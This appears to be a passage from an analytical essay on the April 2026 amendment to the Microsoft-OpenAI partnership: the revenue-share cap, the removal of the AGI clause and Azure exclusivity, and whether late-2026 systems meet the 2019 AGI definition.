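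Amazon had made the exclusivity issue urgent. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to make Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips. Foley reported that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI had insisted in February that Azure's API exclusivity was intact, but that restriction would have made it hard for OpenAI to build a business with AWS. The amendment removed the problem. By the end of July, Amazon had completed its investment and held roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

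The planned share sale gave OpenAI a second reason, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its main risks. With the AGI clause in place, OpenAI would have had to tell investors that a large part of its costs and its distribution depended on an event it could not define precisely and on the verdict of experts it had not named. Investors would have struggled to price that risk. Executives would also have had to be careful whenever they discussed AGI, because an optimistic remark could have moved the share price.

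The cap on the revenue share also helped. The companies did not publish the amount, but Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a figure of $38 billion from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* put the saving at an estimated $97 billion through 2030. Together, the cap and the saving imply that OpenAI would otherwise have paid Microsoft about $135 billion, on revenue of about $675 billion. That forecast assumes several years of very fast growth, so the real saving could be much smaller.

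OpenAI had wanted relief of this kind for some time. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that it had told some shareholders to expect the revenue-share percentage to fall considerably. The percentage stayed the same, but OpenAI got the cap. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation rests on the assumption that the company will start generating cash before its infrastructure spending peaks, which it could not do without the cap.

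At first sight Microsoft made a poor bargain, since it gave up its exclusive licence and perhaps tens of billions of dollars. But it got a good deal in return:

- OpenAI can no longer end the payments by declaring AGI, so Microsoft has a more predictable income until 2030 or until OpenAI reaches the cap.
- Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, about 25 percent by June 2026 according to its annual report, so it benefits indirectly from roughly a quarter of whatever OpenAI saves.
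- Microsoft avoided a legal fight with one of its largest customers. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 percent of its total revenue, and most of this was probably for computing.

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI was starting to worry investors. Foley noted that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent (about $281 billion) of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil early in 2026. OpenAI is more likely to pay for those orders if it is richer and has more ways to sell its products.

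Microsoft also needed exclusive rights less than before. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, pointed out that Microsoft was already working with Anthropic and that customers increasingly want a choice of models. One of them, Wes Miller, thought the amendment would help to "distract regulators" worried about Microsoft locking in its customers. He also saw it as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. This seems right, and it explains why Microsoft accepted in April what it had resisted in 2025, since exclusive rights to a model are worth much less when it is one of several good ones rather than the best.

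OpenAI described the new terms as offering "flexibility, certainty" and greater predictability, which was a fair summary of the business case. In its annual report, Microsoft warns that an alliance may end early or need renegotiation if it "fails to adequately anticipate changing circumstances and interests of a party". The AGI clause was a good example, because the companies wrote it when AGI seemed remote and OpenAI had no other large partners, and neither was still true by 2026.

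Nobody has reported that safety played any part in the talks, and no critic of OpenAI appears to have joined them. OpenAI announced no new safety term to replace the clause. The October agreement had already removed most of the clause's safety purpose by giving Microsoft rights to post-AGI models, but the amendment went further in one respect. The October terms limited who could hold a licence before AGI, whereas OpenAI can now license its most advanced systems to as many companies as it likes. This reduces the risk that a single corporation will control AGI, which had worried the founders, but it makes it harder to ensure that only careful companies have access to a dangerous system.

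### One declaration under three versions of the contract

To compare the versions of the terms, suppose each is still in force on 1 January 2028, when OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, the declaration also needs the panel's approval, which in this example takes six months.

| Microsoft's right | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms, with the panel verifying AGI on 1 July 2028 | April 2026 terms |
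|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Does not cover the AGI system; probably continues for earlier models | Continues through 2032 and covers the AGI system, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Continues through 2032 and probably covers the AGI system; unknown whether any guardrails apply |
| Research IP | Probably excludes the methods specific to AGI; exact terms unknown | Ends on 1 July 2028 | Unknown: it may end at AGI, end after 2030 or have ended already |
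| Exclusivity | Does not cover the AGI system; unknown for earlier models | Ends on 1 July 2028 | Ended in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Unknown; may exclude sales of the AGI system | Ends on 1 July 2028, perhaps with deferred payments still due | Continues through 2030 or until OpenAI reaches the cap |

The 2019 column is the most severe for Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could have shut it out of the new system on the day the board declared AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost nothing important on that day, and nothing at all if the panel had rejected the claim. Under the April terms, as far as anyone outside can tell, the declaration would have no contractual effect.

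The cap on revenue-share payments took over the financial role of the AGI clause. Suppose OpenAI earns $100 billion in 2028, spread evenly over the year, owes Microsoft 20 percent, and has its AGI verified at midyear. Under the October terms, it would pay $10 billion for the first half of the year and then stop. Under the April terms, its payments would depend on how much of the $38 billion cap it had already paid. If it had paid $30 billion by the start of the year, it would pay the last $8 billion by late May, about five weeks before payments would have stopped under the October terms. If it had paid only $10 billion, it would owe the full $20 billion for 2028 and another $8 billion in 2029.

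PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, so the first case may be closer to what happens. But the companies have not said which payments count towards the cap. OpenAI will reach it sooner if all payments since the partnership began count than if only those made after April 2026 do.

Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that the revenue share would last until AGI or through 2030, and Muppidi and colleagues also gave 2030 as the end date in the original agreement. The April amendment therefore kept the date and removed the possibility that AGI would end the payments earlier. Field described the old payments as continuing "in perpetuity" until AGI, which is probably wrong.

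### Whether the systems of late 2026 meet the 2019 definition

When the companies signed the 2019 contract, no system came close to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. By late 2026, it is a serious question whether one does. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era".

On a plain reading, the best systems still fall short. Much paid work is physical, such as building houses, cooking meals, driving and caring for patients. A model in a data centre can advise on that work but can't do it, and robots can't yet do enough of it to make up the difference. Even if computer work makes up 55 percent of an economy's work by value, a system that does only computer work would have to outperform people at about 91 percent of it to reach half of the total, so being better at programming, mathematics and writing would not be enough.

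An AI system's ability to do computer work is also harder to judge than it looks. Most tests give a model a well-defined task and check the answer, but people in office jobs also have to work out which tasks matter, deal with colleagues and customers, and take responsibility when something goes wrong. A system could outperform a person on most of the tasks in a job and still be worse at the whole job.

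The definition also requires a "highly autonomous" system, which is another obstacle. Microsoft told its investors in 2026 that AI agents able to act on their own may still require human review or other oversight. It also acknowledged that AI products had sometimes had unintended consequences or violated its policies. This is weak evidence about what the technology can do, since lawyers list many possible problems in such documents, and a company may require oversight of a system that rarely needs it. But a board that wanted to call a system highly autonomous would have had to explain why its largest distributor still said that people might need to check the system's work.

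There is a reasonable case on the other side. The 2019 definition does not explicitly include manual labour in "work", and a board might have argued that a software company's contract covered only work that software can do. It could also have compared the system with an average worker, who is easier to outperform than a specialist. Brockman personally believed in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, and the board would have relied heavily on people like him for technical advice.

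The wording "a system" might also have helped OpenAI. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, and a contract that covers "a system" rather than a model would probably count both, since customers use them together. A high score on one test is still weak evidence of ability at most paid work, but the choice of what to count as the system could have changed the results on harder tests too.

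Probably no system available in late 2026 meets the 2019 definition, mainly because these systems fall short on physical work, but OpenAI's board could probably have declared AGI in good faith. Such a declaration would have been almost impossible to defend in 2023. The definition's vagueness mattered much less then, because every system was far below any possible reading of it.

If the 2019 terms had still applied in September 2026, the board could have chosen whether to declare Astra to be AGI. If it had, Microsoft would have lost the right to use Astra and its successors, though it would probably have kept the earlier GPT models. Microsoft would surely have sued, and a judge would have had to decide whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical work such as plumbing. Microsoft would have had an alternative in the meantime because, as Malik noted, it was already adding Anthropic's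 Claude models to parts of Copilot. The loss would have hurt it much less than in 2023, when its AI products depended on OpenAI.

Declaring Astra to be AGI would have given the public little protection. The clause would have kept the model only from Microsoft, and OpenAI could still have sold it directly or through Amazon. If the board had decided that Astra was not AGI, Microsoft could have used it as ordinary pre-AGI technology, even though OpenAI had rated it "critical" for cybersecurity. In both cases, safety decisions such as how long to test Astra and who could use its hacking abilities would have depended on OpenAI's own procedures.
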